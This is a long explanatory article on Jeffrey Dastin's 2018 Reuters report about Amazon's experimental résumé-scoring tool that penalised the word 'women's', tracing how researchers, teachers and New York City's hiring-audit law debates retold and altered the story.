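# How Jeffrey Dastin's Amazon recruiting story became a standard example of algorithmic bias

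## What Reuters reported in October 2018

Algorithmic bias is a computer system's systematic tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. One of its most familiar examples is an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The example appears in research, lectures, policy papers and arguments over hiring law, and nearly all of these accounts go back to a single news story.

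Reuters published Jeffrey Dastin's story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), on 10 October 2018. Dastin, a Reuters journalist writing from San Francisco, relied on five people who knew the project and spoke on condition of anonymity. The story is short and a good part of it concerns other companies, so the account of Amazon's tool is a few hundred words long.

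### The tool

Amazon set up the team in its Edinburgh engineering hub, where it grew to around a dozen people. They had been building programs since 2014 to automate the search for talent. Such a tool would have been useful to Amazon, whose worldwide headcount more than tripled between June 2015 and the date of the story, to 575,700. One of Dastin's sources called the idea a "holy grail", an engine that would take in 100 résumés and pick the best five for Amazon to hire. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon's site.

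Dastin's story is less clear about which stage of hiring the tool was meant for. Rieke and Bogen (2018), in *Help Wanted*, a report on hiring algorithms for the research and advocacy group Upturn, divide the process into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Sourcing means looking for potential recruits, whether or not they have applied, and screening means sorting or ranking applicants. Dastin describes both. Near the top of the story, he writes that the programs reviewed job applicants' résumés, but further down he writes that the team wanted software that would crawl the web and spot promising candidates. The same models could have served both purposes, or the project could have changed direction. Dastin does not say which, and the answer affects how one reads Amazon's reply.

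The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data, the past examples in which a computer looks for patterns, were résumés submitted to Amazon over a ten-year period, mostly by men. Many of these applicants presumably never worked there. Usually, each training example also has a label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as "hired" or "not hired". Training adjusts the weight given to each term until the model's scores fit the labels as closely as possible, and the model then applies the same weights to new résumés.

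According to Dastin's sources, the models learned to give little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write various kinds of code. This is roughly what one would expect, since a term that appears on nearly every résumé does little to separate one candidate from another. The models therefore relied on other differences, some of which had little to do with competence.

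### The two failures

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not scoring men and women alike for software development and other technical jobs. The models penalised résumés that included the word "women's", as in Dastin's example, "women's chess club captain". They also downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They favoured candidates who described themselves with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

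Each of these terms is a proxy, a feature that is not itself sex or race but correlates with it. A degree from a women's college makes it almost certain that an applicant is a woman, and "women's" before the name of a club is nearly as strong a signal. "Executed" is a much weaker one, since many women use the word and many men don't. Dastin does not say whether the models received applicants' sex separately, but they could have penalized women without it. Rieke and Bogen write that removing sex or race from a model's inputs does not stop it from reproducing patterns of bias. They mention an employer that wanted to keep workers longer and found that distance from the workplace best predicted how long they stayed, but distance also correlated strongly with race.

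Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to "these particular terms", but the sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. Each model had 50,000 terms. An engineer could quickly neutralise "women's", but would struggle to work out which of the other terms carried some of the same information. The sources were describing a risk, and none of them told Reuters that the models did discriminate in other ways after the edits, although some coverage from the same day reads as if this had happened.

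The second failure gets one short paragraph in the story and tends to attract less notice. Because of problems with the underlying data, the models often recommended unqualified people "for all manner of jobs", and the results were almost random. This is compatible with the first failure, because a score that is mostly noise as a measure of ability can still consistently penalize a particular word, although a purely random ranking would treat men and women alike. The two failures may also have occurred in different models among the 500, or in different years, but Dastin's account is too brief to tell.

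Dastin writes that Amazon disbanded the team "by the start of last year", meaning by the start of 2017, at least 21 months before the story came out. Work had begun in 2014, and the team seems to have carried on for a year or more after Amazon noticed the problem, which it had done by 2015. Dastin's two reasons for the closure are that executives "lost hope for the project" and that the technology was returning near-random results. The bias may well have contributed to the loss of hope, and the headline mentions it alongside the scrapping, but Dastin never states that Amazon dropped the tool because it discriminated against women.

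### The sources and Amazon's reply

Five people is a respectable number of sources for a story of this kind, but Dastin does not attribute every detail to all of them. He attributes the star ratings to "some of the people" and the preference for "executed" and "captured" to one person. He attributes the penalty on "women's" and the downgrading of the two colleges to his sources more generally. He does not say what jobs the five held, and he quotes no internal document, code or test result.

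Amazon's response changed during the day. The first version of the Reuters story survives in reprints such as Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). In that version, Amazon declined to comment on the recruiting engine or its challenges and said only that it was committed to workplace diversity and equality. Reuters' later version includes Amazon's statement that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Fortune added the same statement to Meyer (2018), *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, and noted the update.

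Dastin's sources, by contrast, said that Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on its rankings. That passage was already in the first version of the story, so Amazon had the chance to contradict it. In the updated version, Dastin reports that the company did not elaborate on its statement or dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

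The two accounts may be compatible. If recruiters browsed the tool's suggestions while looking for people to approach, that would be sourcing, and Amazon could plausibly say that nobody used the tool to "evaluate" a candidate. On a less charitable reading, the statement is a narrow denial that avoids the question of whether recruiters saw the tool's suggestions. Either way, the story shows at most that some recruiters saw some of the output of an experimental system. How much it influenced them is unknown. Recruiters who "never relied solely" on a ranking could still have been affected by it. Rieke and Bogen warn that ordered lists and numerical scores may influence recruiters more than anyone realises, and that there is too little research on how recruiters act on them.

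### Gaps in the account

Dastin leaves out some of the figures a statistician or a lawyer would ask for first. He gives no selection rates, meaning the share of women and the share of men whom the tool recommended, and no figure for the size of the effect. The word "women's" might have lowered a candidate's rating by a fraction of a star or by three stars, and the story is equally consistent with both. He quantifies the make-up of the training data only with the word "most". A graphic with the story compares the share of men and women at large technology companies, but it carries a note that Amazon does not disclose the gender breakdown of its technical workforce.

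Dastin explains that the models learned from patterns in past résumés, but he does not say what outcome, if any, Amazon had attached to each one as a label. This is probably the most consequential gap in the story. The label could have been a recruiter's decision to interview or hire the applicant, or the performance rating that a manager later gave to those who got the job. Or the models may have had no outcome to predict, and simply scored new candidates by their resemblance to earlier ones. The bias would have come from recruiters' judgment in the first case, from managers' judgment in the second, and from who chose to apply to Amazon in the third. Dastin's explanation that most of the résumés came from men is incomplete without this information, since a shortage of women in the data does not by itself make a model count the word "women's" against a candidate.

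Dastin also did not identify any applicant who lost a job or an interview because of the tool. This is weak evidence that nobody did. Rachel Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told him that suing over automated hiring could be extremely difficult, partly because candidates might never know that an employer had used it. People whom Amazon's tool passed over while crawling the web would have been even less likely to find out, because they had never applied.

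### Amazon's later hiring tools

One of Dastin's sources said Amazon still used a "much-watered down version" of the engine for simple tasks such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said a new team had formed in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, "this time with a focus on diversity".

In 2022, Vox's technology site Recode reported on a leaked internal memo about a tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation. ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign*, an article in the recruiting trade press, summarises the Recode report. The tool picks out applications that resemble the résumés of current employees who perform well. For certain corporate and warehouse jobs, it then moves those applicants straight to an interview without involving a recruiter. This gives a rough idea of what the model treats as success, which was missing in 2018. That choice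 is not obviously safe. Rieke and Bogen use almost the same case to show how bias gets in. If an employer's performance reviews favour men, a model that learns from the best-reviewed staff may come to favour men as well.

An internal Amazon paper from 2021, which Recode quoted, claimed that the model was about as precise as the manual process and was "not evidencing adverse impact". Adverse impact is the American legal term for a practice that selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. If Amazon measured this properly, it ran the test that is missing from the story of the first tool, but ERE's article gives no figures to support the claim.

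Amazon has since described such a system on an undated public page about its use of machine learning in hiring. For some types of role, software identifies candidates who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés, and recruiters review all the others. As described, the software can advance applicants faster but cannot reject anyone by itself. That limits the harm it can do, but a group it seldom picks would still wait longer and have to pass a review that others skip. Amazon says that it monitors outcomes by gender and race and that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the tool, but again it publishes no rates.

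A more recent Amazon page describes technology that assesses, during initial screening, how well candidates fit a role. Candidates who reach the interview stage with its help are 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first round of interviews than those Amazon evaluated without it. This suggests that the technology predicts what interviewers will think, and perhaps that its results are not almost random, as the first tool's were. The figure does not measure how women fare compared with men.

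Some of this work still happens in Edinburgh. An advertisement from November 2025, Amazon's *Senior Research Scientist, Intelligent Talent Acquisition* (2025), describes a group there whose products include "duplicate profile detection, and automated applicant evaluation". The first matches the task that Dastin's source said Amazon had salvaged from the old engine, and the second matches the name of the tool in the leaked memo. The group is therefore likely to have some continuity with the team in the Reuters story, though the advertisement doesn't include its history. Another job posting, Amazon's *Software Development Manager, Lead Generation and Detection Services (LEGENDS)*, indicates the scale of the work by mentioning "millions of applicants" to be matched to suitable roles.

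Amazon now offers hiring software to other employers. On 28 April 2026 its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released a preview of Connect Talent, a product for filling many jobs quickly. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) describes AI agents that interview candidates by voice at any hour, run assessments and score the results. An AWS executive told Reuters that applicants will know AI is screening them, according to Allwork.Space's *Amazon Launches AI-Led 'Connect Talent' To Automate Interviews, Speed Mass Hiring* (2026). AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* says that the product draws on technology Amazon uses for its own mass hiring, and that recruiters "make the final call".

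This system differs from the one Dastin described. It uses a job description and a candidate's answers, whereas the old one used the vocabulary of past résumés. AWS argues that scoring every candidate by the same criteria helps reduce human preconceptions. It may, but consistency alone is a weak safeguard, because a model could consistently take the same number of points off every résumé containing "women's".

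## How researchers and teachers took up the story and changed its details

### The first days

Other outlets began rewriting Dastin's story within hours. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, links to 34 articles in its entry on the tool, *Incident 37*. Thirty of the 34 are from 2018, and two are from Reuters. Twenty-two of the headlines include "sexist" or "sexism", words that Dastin did not use. The BBC, the Independent and the Telegraph put "sexist AI" in quotation marks, although nobody in the Reuters story said it.

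The articles themselves often differ from Dastin's in smaller ways. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) calls the tool a "trial project", which is close to Dastin's "experiment". But ITPro's *AI recruitment tool pulled by Amazon for sex bias* describes a system "used by the company for recruitment", and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon axes AI recruiting tool that wasn’t too keen on women* (2018) describes Amazon as "using" AI on résumés since 2014, where Dastin wrote "building". That change implies that Amazon used the tool, which Amazon and Dastin's sources disagreed about.

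Some retellings also changed the dates and motives. SiliconANGLE wrote that Amazon "recently" had to shut the tool down, and a Tech.co article said Amazon had scrapped it "earlier this month", although Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The present-tense "scraps" in Reuters' headline probably contributed to the confusion. According to the headline of Meyer's article in Fortune, Amazon killed the tool because it couldn't stop the discrimination, and Recruiter's first sentence gives much the same reason. Boing Boing's headline called the tool "sexism-fighting", but Dastin wrote only that Amazon wanted to mechanise the search for talent.

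By 12 October the story was already serving as a lesson for other employers. That day, the State Library of Queensland's *Unconscious bias* (2018) retold it on a blog for businesses and added women's sports to the list of things that could count against a candidate. Goodman (2018), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawyer whom Dastin had quoted, explained the case the same day in the organization's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. Later authors cite her explanation alongside Dastin's story or in place of it.

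Goodman filled the largest gap in Dastin's account by explaining what the models learned to predict. She wrote that the software took in the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, who were overwhelmingly men, and that a program designed to find similar résumés is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. This clear explanation may be right, but Dastin wrote that the résumés came from applicants, and Goodman cited no source for the tool other than Reuters. She also wrote that Amazon dropped the project "just a year" after 2014, and gave "women's rugby team" as an example of a penalised phrase.

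She was mainly concerned about other employers. She argued that hiring tools look for people who resemble a group somebody has designated as desirable, so they launder human bias through software instead of removing it. She did not say that Amazon's tool had sorted candidates by race, but she warned that such tools could also do this through zip codes, languages or membership in a Black student union.

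### Fairness papers and legal scholarship

Pessach and Shmueli (2020) mention the case in the introduction to a survey of ways to measure and improve algorithmic fairness. They place it between COMPAS, an algorithm used in the American criminal justice system, and a Google advertising system that showed ads for high-paying executive jobs to men more often than to women. Their short account of Amazon is accurate, and more cautious than Dastin's about the cause. Dastin states that the bias arose because the models learned from mostly male résumés, whereas they call the male-dominated data "one suspected reason".

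The survey returns to COMPAS when it defines its measures, because COMPAS has error rates to compare. COMPAS falsely predicted future crimes for African-Americans at twice the rate for white people. Another measure, which divides one group's selection rate by the other's, would suit a recruiting tool better. A common legal rule of thumb sets the minimum at 80%. Without those selection rates for Amazon's tool, the case can introduce a survey like this one but can't serve as a worked example.

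Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp (2020), in *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms*, rely on the case more heavily. They propose a law requiring employers to publish reports on their hiring software, and they use Amazon to argue that bias currently comes to light only when outsiders expose it. That is how the public found out, though Amazon had found the problem itself by 2015. Their abstract accurately describes an experimental algorithm that downgraded résumés when "women's" came before an activity. But they later write that Amazon used "its own workforce over the past 10 years as training data", that this workforce was mostly white and male, and that the model "associated non-white and female individuals with a lack of success".

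Dastin reported nothing about candidates' race, and the word "racial" occurs only once in his story, in the name of Goodman's programme at the ACLU. The claim probably came from two sources in Costa and colleagues' footnotes. For the make-up of the workforce they cite a 2014 Forbes article on Amazon's diversity figures, and for the bias they cite Goodman, whose account had already replaced applicants with employees. Together, these sources suggest a model trained on white men. The passage cites Dastin only for uncovering the project, "presumably using a secret source within Amazon", although he mentions five sources in his second paragraph.

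Barrak (2021) repeats the claim in much the same words in *Toward a traceable, explainable, and fair JD/Resume recommendation system*, a doctoral research proposal at Polytechnique Montréal. For this passage Barrak cites three secondhand sources (Costa and colleagues, the Forbes article and Goodman) but not the original Reuters story.

Two legal papers changed different details. *Análisis jurídico de la discriminación algorítmica en los procesos de selección laboral* (2020) states that the algorithm found other ways to detect applicants' sex after Amazon corrected it. Dastin's sources had described this only as a possibility. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) is more careful. It notes Amazon's denial, then supposes as a thought experiment that the tool had been used in the EU and asks how the Court of Justice would classify the discrimination. The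 legal analysis can be sound even if some of the facts are wrong, but the paper says the tool was under development in 2017 and attributes the bias to unequal hiring rates in the past, whereas Dastin describes only who applied.

According to the same paper, Amazon said that the algorithm "was never actually used". This overstates Amazon's denial in the company's favor, so not all the changes to the story make Amazon look worse.

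### Courses, a textbook and the incident database

The story reached classrooms quickly. Harvard hosts a course essay on machine learning at Amazon that cited Dastin's article in November 2018. Université Paris-Saclay's course site carries the article's full text, and a site at Emory University also has a copy. A computer science page at the University of California, Davis, carries Goodman's explanation, so some students there may know the version with the existing engineers and the rugby team better than Dastin's.

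*Ethics of Data and Analytics* (Martin, 2022), a textbook that pairs journalism with theory, reprints Dastin's article as the first reading in a chapter on discrimination. Its editor, Kirsten Martin, is a professor of technology ethics at the University of Notre Dame. The chapter continues with an article on credit scores and excerpts from two academic works, Barocas and Selbst's 2016 law review article "Big Data's Disparate Impact" and a piece on the limits of antidiscrimination discourse. Students can therefore apply the academic arguments to Amazon's tool. The contents list marks other readings as excerpts but not Dastin's, so students apparently get the whole story, including the near-random results.

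Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Fairness*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, quotes Dastin on the word "women's" and the two colleges. It also says that Google trained a model on its own past hiring decisions, found that this had built in a bias, and abandoned the experiment. For the Google story, it cites only a blog post by Hyer, a company with an employment app. This is weak support, and the story is so similar to Amazon's that it may be a garbled version of it.

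The teaching case opens with the claim that such tools "were supposed to remove human bias from hiring", which recalls Boing Boing's headline. Its first discussion question is whether Amazon and Google acted in good faith. A student who believes Amazon set out to reduce bias will probably answer more generously than one who has read that it wanted an engine to pick the top five résumés out of 100.

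The advocacy group Privacy International keeps a collection of examples with links to learning resources. One example, *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, says that Amazon used the tool from 2014 to early 2017 and then "abandoned its use" because it could not ensure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. It cites Reuters but omits Amazon's denial and the near-random results. Goodman and Ethics Unwrapped also leave out those results when they explain why Amazon gave up on the tool.

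The AI Incident Database's entry on the tool was written carefully only in places. Its title now says that an experimental tool "allegedly" displayed bias, whereas what seems to be an earlier title, shown in the database's *Report 625*, was "Female Applicants Down-Ranked by Amazon Recruiting Tool". Yet the entry still lists Amazon, under the heading "Alleged", as having "developed and deployed" a system that harmed applicants. It dates the incident to 10 August 2016, which matches no event in Dastin's story. It also attributes to Amazon a statement by Dastin's anonymous sources that recruiters never relied solely on the tool. Coming from Amazon, that statement would have been close to an admission that recruiters relied on the tool to some extent.

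The database's 34 reports mostly measure press coverage in late 2018. Scholarly citations would be a better measure of the story's uptake among academics, but they are hard to count because authors cite it differently. Costa and colleagues date the article 9 October, Ethics Unwrapped dates it 10 October, and a later journal article dates it 11 October. Some authors cite Goodman or another paper instead, and since 2022 they have also been able to cite the reprint.

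### Papers of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to cite the case as the technology has changed. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which compares large language models with a hiring model already in commercial use, cites Amazon as an earlier warning. Its one-sentence summary of the penalty on the word "women's" is accurate, but it dates the case to 2018 and, oddly, places it "decades before LLMs". It also cites Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment, which, unlike the Amazon case, provides a measured effect. Identical résumés received 50% more callbacks under White-sounding names than under African American ones.

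*Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on fairness in automated machine-learning tools, names Amazon, Apple and HireVue as high-profile cases that show the risk to a company's reputation. Making this point takes very few of the original facts, because the publicity itself is the evidence. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute opens a summary of research on AI recruiting by asking readers whether they remember the headline from 2018.

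Capasso, Arora and colleagues (2025) cite the story directly but depart furthest from it in *On the Right to Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in a Cambridge University Press journal. They say that Amazon's tool learned from data on "dominantly white male chief executive officers (CEOs) and software engineers" and recommended men over women for "such top positions". The only chief executive in Dastin's story is HireVue's, who spoke in favor of automated hiring. They may have merged the case with the research on Google's ads for executive jobs, which often appears beside it, but this is a guess. A few pages later they cite Dastin accurately, using the women's colleges to show how a résumé can reveal an applicant's sex.

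*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) adds sororities and organisations such as "Women in Tech" to the list of penalised items. Goodman's substitution of a rugby team was harmless because "women's rugby team" contains the penalised word, "women's". "Sorority" and "Women in Tech" do not contain it, so these additions are new claims about the models that Dastin did not report.

### The retellings compared

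The table includes accurate retellings as well as altered ones. These are examples and not a measured error rate.

| Source | Retelling | What Dastin wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | The software learned from existing engineers' résumés. | The models learned from résumés submitted over ten years. |
| Costa and colleagues; Barrak | Amazon trained the tool on its own mostly white and male workforce. | Most résumés came from men. He reported nothing about applicants' race. |
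| *Análisis jurídico de la discriminación algorítmica en los procesos de selección laboral* | After the correction, the algorithm found other ways to detect sex. | There was no guarantee that it would not find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. |
| Privacy International | Amazon used the tool from 2014 to early 2017. | A team began building it in 2014. Recruiters looked at its recommendations, but Amazon denied using it to evaluate candidates. |
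| Capasso and colleagues | The data covered white male chief executives and software engineers. | The bias concerned software developer and other technical jobs. |
| *Beyond the Algorithm* | The tool penalised sororities and "Women in Tech". | It penalised "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. |
| Pessach and Shmueli | The system discriminated against women, particularly for technical jobs. | The same. |
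| *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* | The model marked down résumés containing "women's". | The same. |
| Ethics Unwrapped | The model penalised "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. | The same, in a direct quotation. |

The accurate versions are mostly short and stay close to the detail about the word "women's". Several of the altered ones go wrong in explaining what the models learned from, which is also the part Dastin describes in the least detail. Goodman says they learned from existing engineers, Privacy International says past hiring decisions, and Costa and colleagues say the whole workforce. Each explanation is plausible, but Dastin left the question open, and all three present their answers as part of what happened.

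### Why the story travels well

None of these authors asks why this case has lasted, so any explanation is an interpretation. Amazon's fame must have helped, and so must the word "women's", which makes the unfairness obvious to readers who know no statistics. The usual account of the bias also fits in one sentence: most of the past résumés came from men, so the computer learned to prefer men.

COMPAS takes longer to teach than the Amazon story because a lecturer has to explain why a system can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of error about each. The lecturer also has to cover a dispute. Martin's textbook follows the original investigation of COMPAS with an article in which researchers call such bias mathematically inevitable.

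Amazon's tool has had no comparable follow-up. Amazon gave Reuters only its brief denial, and outsiders have had no model or data to re-examine. An author who cites the case therefore has no rival account to address, and little besides Dastin's article of a few hundred words to check the details against.

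## How the story was used in debates on hiring law, 2020 to 2026

### The New York hearing

In November 2020 the New York City Council's Committee on Technology held a hearing on a bill to regulate hiring software. At least three people who submitted testimony mentioned Amazon's tool, and two of them altered the story. They also disagreed about the bill, so both sides cited the same case.

The bill, Int. 1894, dealt with the sale of "automated employment decision tools". According to Ars Technica's *New York City proposes regulating algorithms used in hiring* (2021), it would have required vendors to audit their products for bias every year and give customers the results, and employers to tell candidates that software had helped assess them. The article introduces the subject with the Reuters story, but says Amazon scrapped the tool "because it discriminated against women", a reason Dastin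 never gives outright.

The New York Civil Liberties Union, the state affiliate of Goodman's organisation, opposed the bill as drafted. *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (2020) cites Dastin twice. The first citation supports a general statement that automated systems have produced "sexist" outcomes. The second supports the point that a law about sales would not cover an employer that builds its own tool, as Amazon did. This second use of the story is sound because it relies only on the undisputed fact that Amazon developed the tool in-house.

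Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, also thought the bill was too weak. In *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq* (2020), he said that Amazon had trained the system on the résumés of "successful applicants" and that it had learned to copy the discrimination of human employers. His source was The Verge's rewrite of Dastin's story. Dastin wrote only that people had submitted the résumés to Amazon, not that Amazon had hired them. Like Goodman's version, Cahn's makes the story about whom Amazon chose rather than who applied.

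Fox Cahn's main objection was that the bill required an audit but did not ban tools that did badly in one, so a vendor could find bias in its product and keep selling it. That objection doesn't depend on the Amazon case. He attached a letter from 12 organisations that declined to support the bill, among them the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and Upturn, which had published Rieke and Bogen's report. In the letter, which doesn't mention Amazon, the groups argued that an audit before sale can't establish whether a tool complies with the city's discrimination law, because compliance depends on who applies for a particular job with a particular employer. They also wanted workers and applicants to be able to sue, and feared that the law would otherwise be "little more than a dead letter".

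Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, cited the same case in strong support of the bill. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020) is accurate about the word "women's" and the two colleges. But she said Amazon developed the tool "with the stated goal of increasing workforce diversity" and achieved the opposite. Dastin mentions a focus on diversity only when describing the later Edinburgh team.

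The altered version supports her argument better than the original does. She concluded that even Amazon, with almost unlimited resources, could not fix bias in hiring with technology alone. Amazon's failure would be good evidence for this if the company had set out to increase diversity. But Dastin reported that it wanted to automate the search for talent, and that it abandoned a tool that was biased and also returned nearly random results. Amazon may have dropped the tool because it couldn't remove the bias, or because the tool worked too poorly to be worth fixing.

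Stoyanovich also recommended that audits check whether a tool works at all, and asked whether it could identify promising candidates better than a coin flip. The Amazon tool's near-random results would have illustrated this point well, but she left them out, as many retellings do.

Other contributors did not use the story. Manish Raghavan, then a researcher at Cornell, called the bill a step in the right direction in *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020). He warned that a tool could recommend people from every group at similar rates and still be worse at identifying the best candidates in one of them. Ars Technica reports that the founders of two hiring-software companies, HiredScore and Pymetrics, backed the bill at the hearing. A trade association for background-checking firms opposed it because of the burden on its members. Amazon's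 tool was therefore one example among several and did little to settle the disagreement, which was over whether a weak audit law was better than none.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The council passed the bill by 38 votes to 4 on 10 November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. By then, amendments had addressed some of the critics' objections. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from using an unaudited tool, whether they bought it or built it, and requires the auditor to be independent. The first change closes the loophole that Schwarz had illustrated with Amazon. This is probably the closest the story comes to having a traceable effect on the law, but the council could have made the change for other reasons, and the law doesn't mention Amazon.

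The critics did not win a ban on tools with poor audit results or a new right to sue, although the law preserves any rights that candidates already had.

Under the law, an automated employment decision tool uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. Employers use that output to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgment in screening candidates for jobs or employees for promotion. The city later adopted a rule that narrowed the last part, so that a tool counts only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

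An employer that uses such a tool must get a new bias audit every year and publish a summary. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

The audit centres on a figure called the impact ratio. For a tool that decides who moves forward, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its candidates who advance. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group that did best:

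impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool advances 12% of men and 8% of women to the next stage. The impact ratio for women is 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67, so a woman is two-thirds as likely as a man to advance. That is below the 80% rule of thumb, but New York only requires employers to publish the ratio and sets no minimum. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

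Some tools, like Amazon's with its star ratings, score candidates without selecting anyone. For these, auditors use a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all candidates. In one of the city's examples, a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit" puts 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women above the median, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.82.

This measure can miss a disparity among the highest scores. If 25 of 50 men and 25 of 50 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if the five highest scores all belong to men. Amazon's engine was supposed to pick the best five résumés out of 100, so only those five scores would have mattered.

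This law does not require an employer to act on a bad ratio. The city's guidance refers employers to the separate laws against discrimination to decide what action they need to take. The fines are for using a tool without an audit or without the required disclosures, and the city makes employers responsible for the audit. Some coverage gave a different impression, including Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring*, which said that the city would fine employers and vendors for "undisclosed or biased AI use".

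Brookings, a prominent think tank that discloses Amazon as a donor, also retold the Amazon case as background to the law. In its version, Amazon discovered the problem in 2018, at least two years after Dastin says it did. It attributes the bias to Amazon's short history of hiring female engineers and so, like other retellings, substitutes Amazon's employees for its applicants.

### Would it have covered Amazon's tool?

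Amazon had disbanded its team more than six years before the city began enforcing the law, so the question is hypothetical. It is still worth asking because advocates had cited the tool as an example of what regulation should catch.

Amazon's tool easily fits parts of the definition, because its models learned from data how much weight to give each term and a star rating is a simplified output. For the law to apply, the job would also have to be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. Dastin says each model was for a particular location but doesn't list the locations.

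Under New York City's rule, a candidate is someone who has applied for a specific position. According to the city's guidance, the audit and notice requirements do not apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a résumé bank, contact potential candidates or invite applications. Any part of Amazon's project that crawled the web for promising people would therefore have been exempt, but the part that reviewed applicants' résumés could have been covered.

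Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. That rules out the first of the city's three tests but leaves the other two open, because a recruiter could consider several things and still give the star ratings the most weight. If, as Amazon said, no recruiter used the tool to evaluate candidates, the law would not have applied.

On the facts Reuters reported, the law might well not have covered the tool. To be confident that it did, we'd need to know that recruiters used the ratings on people who had applied and that the ratings outweighed everything else. Dastin's story doesn't establish either point. Amazon's later system, which moves some applicants forward before a recruiter has read their résumés, seems more likely to be covered, at least for jobs in New York.

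Even if the law had applied, the audit might not have exposed the behaviour that made the tool famous. Suppose the tool advanced 12% of men and 12% of women whose résumés didn't contain "women's", but rejected every woman whose résumé did, one in ten of them. The selection rate for all women would be 10.8%, and their impact ratio would be 0.90, well above the rule-of-thumb threshold. A tool can therefore treat a small group of women very badly with little effect on the overall rate for women. The audit would, however, have produced selection or scoring rates for men and women, which Dastin's account lacks.

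### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. These penalties are small for a company of Amazon's size, though they could add up over a year.

In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had checked 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline,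 and 75% never reached the department.

Those misrouted calls matter because the department relied mainly on complaints. Goodman had told Dastin that candidates might never know an employer had used software on them. Local Law 144's notice requirement is meant to solve this, but an employer that ignores the law sends no notice, so its candidates have no obvious reason to complain.

Published audits are also scarce. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every one published up to early November 2024 and found 44, which seems very few for a city with so many employers. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company without a published audit is breaking the law or has concluded, perhaps correctly, that its recruiters don't give the software enough weight for the law to apply.

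The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DLA Piper, and may be getting stricter. Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. Much of the alert concerns pricing and subscriptions, so hiring software may not be the department's top priority.

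### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The story reached federal policy in October 2022, when the Biden White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles for automated systems. Its section on algorithmic discrimination lists real cases to show why people need protection, including a hiring tool that "learned the features of a company's employees (predominantly men)" and "rejected women applicants for spurious and discriminatory reasons". The passage doesn't name Amazon, but it illustrates the penalised phrases with "women's chess club captain", the same example Dastin used.

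Both quoted phrases go beyond what Reuters reported. The first replaces applicants with employees, as Goodman had done in 2018. The second is more serious, because Dastin wrote that the models penalised certain résumés but identified nobody whom Amazon turned down as a result. A lower rating might have led to a rejection, but "rejected women applicants" presents rejection as established. The rest of the Blueprint's sentence, that the tool penalised such résumés in its ranking, is accurate and would have been enough.

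The Blueprint's recommendations fit the Amazon case better than its summary does. The Blueprint advises developers to test whether the information a system uses correlates with characteristics such as sex, and to remove or replace any proxies they find. Amazon's engineers faced this problem of proxies with their 50,000 terms.

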